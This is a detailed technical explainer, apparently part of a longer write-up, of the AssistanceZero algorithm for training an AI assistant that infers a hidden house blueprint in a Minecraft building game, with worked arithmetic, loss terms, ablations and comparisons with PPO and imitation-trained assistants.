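Suppose twenty wall blocks are either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The goal head can only give each block a 50% chance of being stone. If the blocks were independent, an all-stone wall would have about a one-in-a-million chance, and nearly all the probability would go to mixed walls that no one would build. An assistant that placed stone in all twenty locations would earn either +20 or −20. Treating the blocks as independent gives the correct average of 0, but wrongly implies that the total would usually be close to 0.

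The connections between blocks matter most when new evidence arrives. If the human places one stone block, the other nineteen must be stone too, but twenty independent probabilities would leave those nineteen at 50%. AssistanceZero runs the network again on the longer history, which now includes the stone block, rather than updating the old probabilities. A network trained on houses with uniform walls can then raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

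The same thing happens inside the search tree. After a simulated human places stone, the human action head receives the updated history and can predict more stone. Another simulation may start and continue with wood. Each simulated future can therefore be consistent, even though no single output of the goal head describes a consistent house.

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) found that predicting Hanabi cards one at a time gave 55% of the benefit of an exact search with 36 times less computation, or 91% with 5 times less. Sampling a whole house this way would mean predicting up to 1,100 blocks in sequence, whereas the goal head predicts them all in one pass.

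In the building game, a perfect network would lose nothing by giving separate probabilities for each location. Each reward depends on a single location, so the correct probabilities for each location after each history would be enough to plan optimally. A trained network captures the connections between locations only as well as it has learned them, since no calculation enforces them. Separate probabilities would not be enough if the players were rewarded only for a complete wall of the right material. The reward estimate for an all-stone wall would then use a probability of one in a million instead of one in two.

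### A less noisy estimate

The basic formula calculates the reward for both players' actions using the belief about the goal after the human's move, so the reward for the assistant's action depends on which human action the simulation sampled.

Suppose an empty location can contain only stone or air in the blueprint, and the goal head puts the chance of stone at 0.7. The assistant places stone there while the human works elsewhere. The human's action has a 0.75 probability of raising the chance of stone to 0.85 and a 0.25 probability of lowering it to 0.25. The formula 2p − 1, where p is the updated chance of stone, gives the assistant's action a reward of 0.7 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.4, but a quarter of the time, a single simulation would make a good placement look worse than doing nothing.

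Laidlaw and colleagues remove this noise by splitting the reward into a part that depends on the human's action and a part that depends on the assistant's:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = Rᴴ(s, aᴴ; θ) + Rᴿ(s, aᴿ; θ)

They then use the new belief for the human's part and the old one for the assistant's:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ [ Rᴴ(s, aᴴ; θ) × p(θ | h′) + Rᴿ(s, aᴿ; θ) × p(θ | h) ], summed over all θ

In the example, the assistant's placement now has a reward of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 in every simulation.

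The two formulas have the same average because evidence cannot change a correct belief in a predictable direction. Averaged over everything the human might do, the new belief equals the old one:

Σ p(aᴴ | h) × p(θ | h′) = p(θ | h), summed over all aᴴ

The numbers in the example satisfy this, since 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.7. The assistant's own action doesn't change this, since it carries no information about the goal. For each goal, Rᴿ doesn't depend on the human's action aᴴ. Averaging Rᴿ over the new beliefs therefore gives the same result as using the old belief directly.

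The argument fails for the human's part, Rᴴ, because it contains aᴴ, which the human chose knowing θ. Suppose the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.3 at some location before the human places stone there, and 0.95 afterwards. The human's action has an expected reward of 0.9 under the new belief and −0.4 under the old one. People place stone mainly where the blueprint shows it, so much of their correct work would count as mistakes under the old belief.

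Some noise remains even with the better formula. If the simulated human places a correct block, the extra reward raises the average for whatever the assistant did in that step, even though the assistant didn't place the block. The value of the next node also depends on which human action the simulation sampled.

### From simulations to a decision

When a simulation reaches a history that has no node yet, it adds a node and runs the network once on that history. The network outputs the priors, the value, the human action probabilities and the belief.

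The simulation then goes back up its path and updates the averages. Suppose it passed through two steps. The estimated reward was 1.3 for the first (0.4 from the assistant and 0.9 from the human) and 0 for the second, in which both players moved. The value head gives the new node a value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return from the second step is 0 + 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, and the return from the first is 1.3 + 0.95 × 7.6 = 8.52. Each return is included in the average for the assistant's action at that step.

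After the last simulation, the assistant's policy is

π_MCTS(aᴿ | h) ∝ N(h, aᴿ)^τ

with an exponent τ of 1.5, which makes frequent choices more likely than their share of the visits. If three actions received 60, 30 and 10 of 100 simulations, the assistant would take them with probabilities of about 70%, 25% and 5%. MuZero uses a similar formula for Atari games but raises the exponent from 1 to 4 over the course of training, so that its choices become less random.

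During training, AssistanceZero also adds random noise to the priors at the root, as AlphaZero does, so the search occasionally tries an action to which the policy head gives a low probability. The noise has separate settings for the type of action and the location. The evaluation commands in *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* switch the noise off.

### One guessed house or an average of all houses

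POMCP would draw one complete house for each simulation. In the example with stone and air, 70% of its simulations would assume stone and give the placement a reward of +1. The other 30% would assume air and give it −1. The average is again 0.4, but single simulations vary much more:

| Method | Reward for the placement in one simulation | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP, one house per simulation | +1 (70%) or −1 (30%) | 0.4 | 0.92 |
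| Average over goals, belief after the human's move | 0.7 (75%) or −0.5 (25%) | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Average over goals, belief before the human's move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

POMCP would have to simulate the placement 84 times to bring the standard error of this one reward down to 0.1. The basic formula would need 27 simulations, and the less noisy formula needs one. POMCP can average out more noise because its simulations are fast. Silver and Veness ran hundreds of thousands per second on their test problems, while AssistanceZero runs a neural network for each simulation.

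Silver and Veness proved that any problem with a hidden state is equivalent to one in which nothing is hidden and the histories serve as states. Any rule for choosing actions earns the same expected reward in both versions and produces the same simulated histories with the same probabilities. They could have searched the second version directly, but that requires a simulator that goes from one history to the next, which they considered usually slower and harder to write.

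AssistanceZero learns most of the simulator that Silver and Veness avoided writing. The human action head and the block rules produce the next history, and the goal head supplies the expected reward. If both heads were exact, AssistanceZero and POMCP would give the same expected result for any plan.

### When the predictions are wrong

A mistake in the goal head directly distorts the rewards. If the real chance of stone in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.7, placing it would have an expected reward of −0.2, but every simulation would assign it 0.4. More simulations would not correct this, since they would all use the same wrong probability. The search also tends to favor placements with this kind of error, because among hundreds of possible placements, those with the highest estimates include many whose probability the goal head has overestimated.

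The goal head and the human action head can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the human action head gives the encouraging action in the example a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75, while the beliefs stay the same. The average belief after the human's move is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.79, although the belief before it was 0.7. The basic formula now gives the placement an average reward of 0.58, while the less noisy one still gives 0.4. In the simulations, stone also becomes more likely simply because a step has passed, so the search may overestimate the benefit of waiting before it places the block. POMCP avoids this inconsistency because it uses the same house to draw the human's actions and calculate the rewards, though that house may be wrong.

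The heads can agree and still be wrong, because they share all but their last layers. If the human wants stone walls but the shared layers represent them as wooden, the goal head may predict wooden walls and the human action head may predict that the human will build them. The simulated human would then seem to confirm the assistant's mistake. The real human would use stone, and the network's next run would include that evidence, but by then the assistant might have placed several wooden blocks.

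Errors can also accumulate over several simulated steps. An unlikely human action produces a history unlike those in the training data, which may make the next predictions worse. MuZero offers some evidence of how much this matters for learned models. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times as long as those used in training. In Atari games, it trained with 50 simulations per move, and its performance rose until about 100 simulations, then declined slightly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* suggests that its model of Atari was less accurate. In AssistanceZero, only the predictions about the human and the goal can accumulate these errors, because the block rules are exact.

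### How far 20 simulations reach

Laidlaw and colleagues use 20 simulations per action in their tests of AssistanceZero because a GeForce 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, can run roughly that many at the speed of the game. By comparison, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second in chess, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AssistanceZero uses 100 simulations per action in training, which is still few compared with the 800 per move that AlphaZero used in its own training. MuZero used only 50 for Atari, but those games have at most 18 actions, while the assistant can place nearly every type of block at many different locations.

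Each simulation adds only one node. Suppose ten of the 20 simulations begin with the same placement, and the human has ten equally likely actions. On average, those ten simulations reach six or seven different histories one step ahead, and only three or four of the simulations continue to a second step. The search therefore compares the immediate rewards of a few promising actions, taking into account the human's most likely moves. Later rewards still count, even those well beyond the second step, but the value head estimates nearly all of them.

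A search this small can still be useful. MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man well even when it trained with too few simulations to try all eight possible actions. AssistanceZero similarly depends on its policy head to propose good candidates. With a single simulation, the released code draws an action from the policy head. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their trained assistant did about as well without search.

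But a small search may also fail to improve on the policy head's suggestions, since AlphaZero does not guarantee an improvement when it has few simulations (*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, 2026). A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this by drawing a limited set of candidate actions at the root, dividing the simulations among them, and repeatedly dropping the weaker ones until one is left. With so few candidates, visit counts are a poor guide for training the policy, so the variant uses the actions' estimated values instead (*MiniZero*, 2023). AssistanceZero keeps the original method and trains its policy head on visit counts, so chance effects in a search of 100 simulations also enter the policy's training targets.

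## Training the network and the design choices that mattered

AssistanceZero starts with random network weights and improves them through games in which a simulated human builds from a blueprint and the assistant tries to help. In each round, the assistant plays for a short time, using tree search for every action. The network then learns from the records of that play, and the updated network guides the next round. The simulated human stays the same throughout training.

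### Rounds of practice

Training consists of 500 iterations, each with four steps:

1. Play 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, with 100 simulations for every assistant action, then pause all the games where they are.
2. Store each 64-step stretch, called a fragment, in a replay buffer. The buffer holds 262,144 steps, equal to the last 16 iterations of play.
3. Draw 65,536 steps from the buffer, and adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors on them.
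4. Give the new weights to the search and resume the games.

When a game ends, a new one starts with another house from the training set.

Laidlaw and colleagues pause the 256 games every 16,384 total steps to update the assistant's weights. A game can last 1,500 steps, so playing all of them to the end could take 384,000 steps without an update.

The buffer keeps fragments whole because the network has a memory, which it can only learn to use from steps in their original order. Fragment length also limits this learning, since training can trace an error back at most 64 steps to something the network should have remembered.

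Laidlaw and colleagues give the first game in each environment a random length so that the 256 games don't all move through the stages of building together. If they did, one iteration might contain only foundations and a later one only finished houses. The researchers also start the human at random places on the site so that the assistant learns to handle more situations.

The 500 iterations add up to about 8.2 million steps, or roughly 5,500 full-length games. At 100 simulations per step, the search runs more than 800 million simulations, nearly all of which need a pass through the network. The network trains on each stored step about four times on average.

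Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how long training took or what hardware they used. The assistant they released may have had a different amount of training from the one in the paper. The instructions in *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* load a checkpoint numbered 2000, four times the number of iterations in the paper, which could mean longer training or a different way of counting.

### The five parts of the loss

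The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each step, it adds up five terms:

L = λ_policy × KL(π_MCTS ‖ π(· | h))  
+ λ_value × (V(h) − G)²  
− λ_reward × log p(θ | h)  
+ λ_prev-rew × KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ))  
− λ_action × log p(aᴴ | h)

G is the discounted reward that the players collected from this step on, and p_old is the goal head's prediction when the step was first played. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The λs are weights, all fixed except λ_prev-rew, which rises during training.

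| Term | What the network learns | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | To propose the actions that the search preferred | 1 |
| Value | To forecast the reward still to come | 0.01 |
| Goal | To predict the blueprint | 3 |
| Earlier goal predictions | To change its predictions about a history only gradually | 0, rising to 30 |
| Human action | To predict the human's action | 1 |

The **policy term** compares the policy head with the search. Suppose the search gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the policy head had given them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is

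0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.3) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.12

and training shifts the policy head towards the search's percentages to reduce it.

The **value term** is a squared error, so an error of 5 becomes 25. That would far outweigh a divergence of 0.12, which may be why the term's weight is only 0.01. The game continues after a fragment ends, so the fragment does not contain all the rewards that G should include. This matters little for the first step, because discounting reduces a reward 64 steps later to under 4% of its value, but the last step is missing almost all its future rewards. Reinforcement learning programs usually fill this gap with the value head's forecast, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain how they handle it.

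The **goal term** compares the goal head's predictions with the real blueprint, which is available to the training program but not to the assistant. At each location, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct block type. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that, among histories that the network cannot tell apart, a location turns out to be stone 70% of the time and air otherwise. Predicting stone with 70% probability gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting it with 90% probability gives 0.76, because the higher loss when the block is air outweighs the lower loss when it is stone. A network that minimises this loss therefore approximates the belief that Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule.

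The **human action term** works the same way, with the human's real action as the correct answer. It needs no hidden information, because the assistant sees every action the human takes.

Only the value term of the loss uses the rewards the players received. The policy head learns from the search, which estimates immediate rewards from the goal head's predictions. If the assistant makes a sensible placement that is wrong for this particular house, the penalty does not directly teach the policy head to place fewer blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the algorithm this way to separate predicting the goal from acting on the prediction.

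### Too much practice on the same houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tends to overfit to the houses it was trained on most recently, learning their particular blueprints instead of patterns that hold for houses in general.

The training settings help explain this. A full-length game spans about 23 iterations, and its last steps stay in the buffer for another 16. If every game runs to full length, the buffer contains about 430 houses on average, and more if some games end early. The network trains on the steps of a full-length game around 6,000 times in total, and the correct blueprint is the same every time. It can reduce its loss by recognising a house from a few blocks and recalling the rest. If one of those houses has glass in a corner of its front wall, the network may predict that entire house whenever a human puts glass in a corner. The human's actions change from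 step to step, so the network has less opportunity to memorise them in this way.

Hu and colleagues also trained their belief network on a constantly refilled buffer and report that this avoided overfitting without any special measures. But the hidden information in Hanabi changes throughout a game, because players draw a new card after each one they play or discard, whereas a blueprint stays the same for up to 1,500 steps.

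The fourth term of the loss counters the overfitting. Whenever the assistant plays a step, the program saves the goal head's prediction. When the network later trains on that step, this term penalises differences between its new prediction and the saved one. The saved prediction reflects less memorisation of the house because the network made it before training on that step, although the network may already have trained on earlier parts of the same game.

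An invented case shows how strong the penalty is. The saved prediction gives a location a 50% chance of stone and a 50% chance of wood, and the blueprint shows stone. If the network were free to choose any probability for this one location, the goal term and the penalty together would be lowest at these values:

| Iteration | Weight of the penalty | Best probability for stone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
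| 50 | 3 | 78% |
| 250 | 15 | 58% |
| 500 | 30 | 55% |

Without the penalty, the network does best by predicting this house with certainty. By the end of training, one house can raise the probability by only about five percentage points.

The network can still learn from many houses. The small changes cancel out if similar histories lead to stone in half the houses and wood in the other half, but they add up if the histories nearly always lead to stone, because the program saves newer predictions as the games go on, each starting from a higher probability of stone. The penalty slows the learning of correct patterns as well as memorisation. This is probably why its weight starts at zero, when the saved predictions come from an almost untrained network and are not worth preserving.

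*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) also uses saved predictions, to stop a network from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. It stores the network's raw outputs for past examples and trains the network to keep reproducing them. A second version also trains on the correct answers for those examples, as AssistanceZero does with the blueprints. AssistanceZero has a slightly different purpose, which is to avoid learning too much from recent houses, but in both cases the saved predictions keep recent data from dominating.

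### The same calculation at every location

The network processes the building site as a three-dimensional grid, with 64 numbers for each location. It passes these numbers through three residual blocks, an LSTM block, three more residual blocks and a second LSTM block, and then to the four heads.

A residual block calculates a correction and adds it to its input, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. Laidlaw and colleagues build each block from two convolutional layers. Each layer computes new numbers for a location from the 5 × 5 × 5 cube around it, so information travels two locations in each direction per layer. The six layers in the first three blocks can carry information 12 locations, more than the full length of the site, so the memory at one location can already depend on the whole building.

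The LSTM blocks provide this memory. Each location has its own memory, which stores information about that location's past and what the convolutional layers bring in from elsewhere. For example, the memory for a location on the north wall might include that the human broke a block on the south wall twenty steps ago.

The convolutional layers and LSTM blocks use the same weights at every location. If the network learns on the left side of the site that walls usually continue in a straight line, it can apply this on the right side too. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. Each convolutional layer has 5 × 5 × 5 × 64 × 64 = 512,000 weights, and the twelve layers together have about 6.1 million. The two LSTM blocks add fewer than 70,000, about 1% of the total.

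Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game that academic laboratories could afford to use for reinforcement learning. Their simulator, written in Python and C, needs only one processor core and runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. Malmo, a Microsoft modification of Minecraft for AI experiments, links the simulator to the real game, translating the person's moves into simulator actions and the assistant's actions into Minecraft moves.

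### Removing the memory or the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested two of these design choices with ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. They trained one assistant without the LSTM blocks and another with the weight of the penalty on goal predictions set to zero. These are the results with a simulated human on houses from the test set:

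| Version | Human place and break actions | Goal completed by both players | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 154 ± 9 | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| No LSTM | 192 ± 11 | 69.0% ± 3.6 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| No penalty | 167 ± 10 | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

The assistant without an LSTM gave no measurable help. Its score in the last column, −0.6%, is indistinguishable from zero; a negative percentage means that mistakes outweighed correct actions. The full method scored 25.8 percentage points higher, with a margin of about 7 points on the difference (the square root of the sum of the two squared error margins), so chance in the choice of test houses cannot explain the gap. The differences in the other two columns are also well outside their margins.

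The LSTM blocks contain only 1% of the weights, so network size does not explain the result either. Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to matter because the assistant has to infer a hidden goal from the history. Even so, the assistant helped surprisingly little without memory. Its input still included the half-built house and which player last changed each location, which should be enough to extend a wall or dig out part of a foundation. The ablation removed memory from all four heads at once, so it does not show which head depended on it most. Assistants trained with PPO, however, did slightly better without memory.

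The evidence for the penalty is weaker. Without it, the assistant built 7.1 percentage points less of the house, with a margin of error of about 6.9 points, and the human took 13 more actions, with a margin of about 13. The pair completed almost the same share of the house either way.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not state what the margins in this table mean, and this affects how much weight the numbers deserve. If they are 90% confidence intervals, like those in the study with human participants, a difference of 7.1 points or more in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. If they are standard errors, it would occur about 30% of the time. The margins are roughly three times as wide as those in the paper's main comparison, which used 1,000 test games, so this test probably used about 100. Testing the same assistants in more games could have settled whether the difference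 is real.

It would not have settled whether the penalty caused the difference. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce assistants of different quality, because they start from different random weights and play different games. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each version. If they trained each one only once, normal variation between runs could explain a gap of 7 points, but it is much less likely to explain the complete failure without an LSTM.

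### Choices without an ablation

Several other parts of AssistanceZero have no ablation. The most important is the human action head, one of the two heads that distinguish the algorithm from AlphaZero. A simple alternative would be a search that assumes the human does nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar assumption in their piKL human model, which plans as though the assistant will stand still. A search of 100 simulations rarely looks far ahead, so predicting the human's next few moves may add little. But the assistant and the human can interfere with each other within a single step, for example by placing a block in the same location.

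They also give no results without the less noisy reward estimate, so it is unclear how much the reduced noise improves the trained assistant. They say they found it helpful to choose the type of action before its location, but they don't report how much it helped.

How many simulations training needs is another open question. At test time, the assistant built 27.3% of the house without search and 27.0% with 20 simulations, a difference far smaller than the error margins. Any benefit of the search must therefore come mainly from training, where it supplies the targets for the policy head. Training with 10, 30 or 300 simulations per action would show how much search those targets require, and could show whether 800 million simulations were more than necessary.

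No ablation tests the goal head separately, and without it the search would need another way to estimate rewards. The closest evidence is that adding a goal prediction task to PPO's training did not produce a better assistant. This is consistent with goal predictions helping when the algorithm plans with them, but PPO differs from AssistanceZero in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

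## Simulated comparisons with PPO and imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues ran two simulated experiments to compare AssistanceZero with other ways of training an assistant. The first compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from rewards without planning. The second compared it with assistants that learned by imitating human players. Each experiment used a different simulated human, so comparing numbers across the two is misleading.

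### Helping a simulated human

The simulated human in the first experiment was a neural network that had learned to predict a person's next action from recordings of people playing, a method called behaviour cloning. Each assistant trained with this simulated human, then played 1,000 games with it on houses from the test set. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house the pair completed, how many blocks the simulated human placed or broke, and how much of the house the assistant built, minus its mistakes.

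| Assistant | Goal completed by both players | Human place and break actions | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0% ± 0.8 |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2% ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3% ± 1.3 |

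AssistanceZero did best on all three measures, by far more than the margins of error. No single measure is enough to judge an assistant, because it could reduce the human's actions just by getting in the way, or build a large share of the house without the pair finishing any more of it.

Alone, the human completed 70.8% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the two completed 79.8%, of which the assistant built 27.0 percentage points and the human about 53. About 18 of the assistant's 27 points therefore replaced the human's work, and the other 9 were parts that the human would have left unfinished. The human's share fell by a quarter, but the number of human actions fell by only a fifth, perhaps because the human spent some actions undoing the assistant's mistakes.

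### Why PPO built so little

A round of PPO training goes as follows:

1. Play 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, as in AssistanceZero's training, but draw every assistant action from the network's current policy instead of running a search.
2. For each action, compare the reward that followed with the reward that the network had forecast.
3. Make the action more likely if the reward beat the forecast, and less likely if it fell short. Once an action's probability has moved by 20% in the direction of the update, there is no further incentive to move it in that round.

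In the standard version of PPO, the blueprint affects training only through the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues think these rewards are too noisy to learn from. Part of the shared reward comes from the human's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Even a sensible placement is sometimes wrong for the particular house.

Suppose a placement is right 60% of the time, earning +1, and wrong 40% of the time, earning −1. Its average reward is 0.2, but by a rough estimate PPO would need around 100 such placements to distinguish this average from zero with reasonable confidence. The human's rewards add more noise. The simulated human places or breaks a block about once every 7.5 steps. If those actions were all correct and came at random times, their total discounted reward would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and PPO would need over 200 placements. AssistanceZero can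 calculate the 0.2 directly if its goal head gives the right probability.

At the start of training, the assistant acts almost at random, so most of its placements are wrong. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it therefore learns from the early rewards mainly that building is bad, and it ends up building little or nothing. It then gets few chances to discover which placements would have been good.

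PPO can learn to build when it knows the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also used it to train a solo builder that sees the blueprint, and this builder completes 96% of a house within five minutes. But it trained for 32 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for the PPO assistants. The two therefore differ in training length as well as in whether they know the goal, though the hidden goal is probably the main difference.

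### Testing the explanation on 21 versions

Laidlaw and colleagues tried hard to make PPO work. They report results for 21 versions that combine several changes:

- removing the network's memory;
- rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which no longer matches the assistance game and could encourage it to keep the human from building;
- adding a block-placing loss, which uses the blueprint to teach the assistant the right block type whenever it places a block where one belongs, and which fades out over the first two million steps;
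- adding a goal head and training it to predict the blueprint, as in AssistanceZero;
- removing PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages varied actions, or its training of the value forecast.

The best version has no memory, rewards only the assistant's own actions and uses the block-placing loss. Otherwise it keeps the standard settings.

Most of the results fit the idea that PPO learns not to build. In 14 of the 21 versions, the assistant's net contribution was within about one percentage point of zero. When Laidlaw and colleagues used the shared reward, they saw some assistants that only moved or stood still, and others that kept placing and breaking the same block. But five versions did build, badly, and made a clearly negative contribution. The worst, at −14.4%, had no entropy bonus.

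Ten pairs of PPO versions differ only in whether the assistant's reward includes the human's rewards. Leaving out the human's rewards increased the assistant's contribution in seven pairs, by between 0.2 and 6.9 percentage points, made no difference in one, and reduced the contribution in two. Noise from the human therefore seems to be part of the problem, but removing it never brought PPO close to AssistanceZero.

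The goal-prediction loss tests another part of the explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO struggles because it has to learn two things from the same noisy rewards: what the goal is and how to act on it. With a goal head, the network can learn about the goal from the blueprints instead. Five pairs of versions differ only in this respect:

| Memory | Reward | Block-placing loss | Built by the assistant, no goal prediction | Built by the assistant, with goal prediction |
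|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Own actions | Yes | 0.0% ± 0.1 | −1.1% ± 1.0 |
| No | Own actions | Yes | 7.2% ± 1.0 | 2.8% ± 1.0 |
| No | Own actions | No | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.6% ± 0.9 |
| Yes | Shared | Yes | −0.6% ± 0.2 | −0.3% ± 0.1 |
| No | Shared | Yes | 0.3% ± 0.3 | −3.0% ± 0.9 |

Adding goal prediction to PPO didn't help, and it made the best version worse, so the difficulty of learning about the goal from rewards can't fully explain PPO's poor results. The goal head shares most of its layers with the policy head, but the policy doesn't have to use the goal predictions, and the rewards that train it are as noisy as before. AssistanceZero uses the predictions to calculate the rewards in its search, which removes much of that noise.

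This reading is less certain because Laidlaw and colleagues did not report how accurate PPO's goal predictions were. If the goal head only memorised the training houses, the test is weak evidence about the value of good predictions. A more direct test would train PPO on expected rewards, so that a placement earned 0.2 every time instead of +1 or −1. If that closed most of the gap, AssistanceZero's advantage would come mostly from less noisy rewards rather than from looking ahead.

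Small differences between PPO versions deserve little weight. Laidlaw and colleagues appear to list the same version twice, with no memory and with rewards only for the assistant's own actions. It built 3.5% of the house in their main comparison and 0.0% in the longer list, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If the two figures come from separate training runs, chance alone can shift a result by several points. That could explain many of the differences between versions, but hardly the 20-point gap between the best of them and AssistanceZero.

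### What the search contributed

AssistanceZero did as well when it took its actions directly from the policy head, without search, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead over PPO. This is also useful in practice, because the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* recommend turning search off on computers without a graphics card.

AssistanceZero and the PPO assistants were not trained with equal amounts of computation. AssistanceZero practised for 8.2 million steps, 1.7 times as many as the PPO assistants, and ran 100 simulations at every step, so it ran its network well over 100 times as often during practice games. PPO might have improved with a similar amount of computation, for instance through many more games. Laidlaw and colleagues say that PPO settled into building almost nothing, which suggests that more of the same training would not have helped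 much, but they publish no learning curves to confirm this.

The trained policy appears to have absorbed the benefit of the search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested it on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games and control of simulated bodies. They switched different uses of the search on and off, and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full program 100%.

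A version that looked only one step ahead to produce its training targets, and otherwise acted without search, scored a median of 46.7%. Using a deeper search for the targets raised the score to 68.5%. Using the deeper search only to choose actions during training raised the score to 66.7%, because better actions led the program into more instructive situations. Doing both raised it to 90.3%. Search during the final test accounted for the remaining improvement, but it made a large difference in only two of the eight tasks.

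AssistanceZero also uses its search in both ways during training, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the two separately.

The experiments also did not test how far ahead the search has to look. Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable results with a search only two steps deep, even in Go. In the building game, an assistant could do fairly well by placing whichever block the goal head predicts with the highest probability, without looking further ahead. If an assistant trained on such one-step choices matched AssistanceZero, good goal predictions would matter more than planning. The comparison with PPO can't settle this, because PPO neither searches nor uses goal predictions to estimate rewards.

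Despite this result, search during play could still help in other settings. A search of only 20 simulations can depart only slightly from the policy head's suggestions, and more simulations may improve performance, according to the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*. The assistant also played with the same simulated human as in training, so it rarely faced unfamiliar situations.

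Search might help more with a less familiar partner, though the MuZero study only modestly supports this. When Hamrick and colleagues tested trained programs on new mazes, searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. But their tasks were mostly predictable and fully visible, unlike a game with a hidden blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the first experiment by saying that AssistanceZero outperforms "model-free RL algorithms", which learn without a model of what will happen next, but PPO is the only such algorithm they tested.

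### Assistants that learn by imitation

The second experiment copies the way companies train language assistants. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of human text (pretraining), then learns to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). RLHF usually comes after that.

For the pretraining stage, Laidlaw and colleagues had the behaviour-cloned human model build houses in 10,000 games. They removed the blueprint from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The resulting assistant takes the action it predicts the human would take next. They compare it to GitHub Copilot, which suggests how to continue a programmer's code.

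A temperature setting of 0.3 makes this assistant cautious. The program raises each action's probability to the power of 1/0.3, about 3.3, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the network gives a probability of 20% to doing nothing and 2% to each of 40 possible placements. After the adjustment, the assistant does nothing about 98% of the time, so it rarely builds unless one placement is much more probable than the others.

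Predicting the human's next action is also a poor way to decide how to help. If the human is halfway along a wall, the most predictable action is to place the next block, but the human is about to do that anyway, so a good helper would start somewhere else.

The SFT assistant addresses this by imitating a helper instead of a builder. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on nine games in which an experienced Minecraft player helped someone build without seeing the blueprint. They tested 540 combinations of training settings in 100 games each, then retested the best 20 in 1,000 games each and kept the one whose assistant built the most.

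The final comparison used a stronger simulated human, piKL, which combines a behaviour-cloned policy with tree search. It also used an AssistanceZero assistant that had trained with piKL.

| Assistant | Goal completed by both players | Human place and break actions | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
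| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The two assistants trained by imitation barely helped. With the SFT assistant, the human took four fewer actions than alone, a difference within the margins of error. With AssistanceZero, the human took 66 fewer actions, a 27% reduction.

Laidlaw and colleagues write that AssistanceZero came first on every measure. Its lead is clear in the last two columns but not in the first, where it is ahead of the SFT assistant by 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 2.5. In the first two columns, AssistanceZero's margins of error are roughly three times as wide as the others, which suggests that it played about 100 games instead of the 1,000 described in the text.

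The two experiments used different simulated humans, so some of their results cannot be compared directly. AssistanceZero saved the human more actions here than in the first experiment, although the human took 179 actions instead of 158. The human here was piKL, which builds much more of the house than the behaviour-cloned human and takes more actions when alone. The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house and the SFT assistant 2.9%, but Laidlaw and colleagues report no test of the two with the same simulated human, so these figures do not show that PPO is better than imitation.

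AssistanceZero had an advantage in this experiment because it trained with piKL, the simulated human used in the test. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the SFT assistant's settings using the behaviour-cloned human, so piKL was new to it. This probably hurt its performance, but the gap of 23 percentage points is large, and the SFT assistant also did badly with real people, who were new to both assistants.

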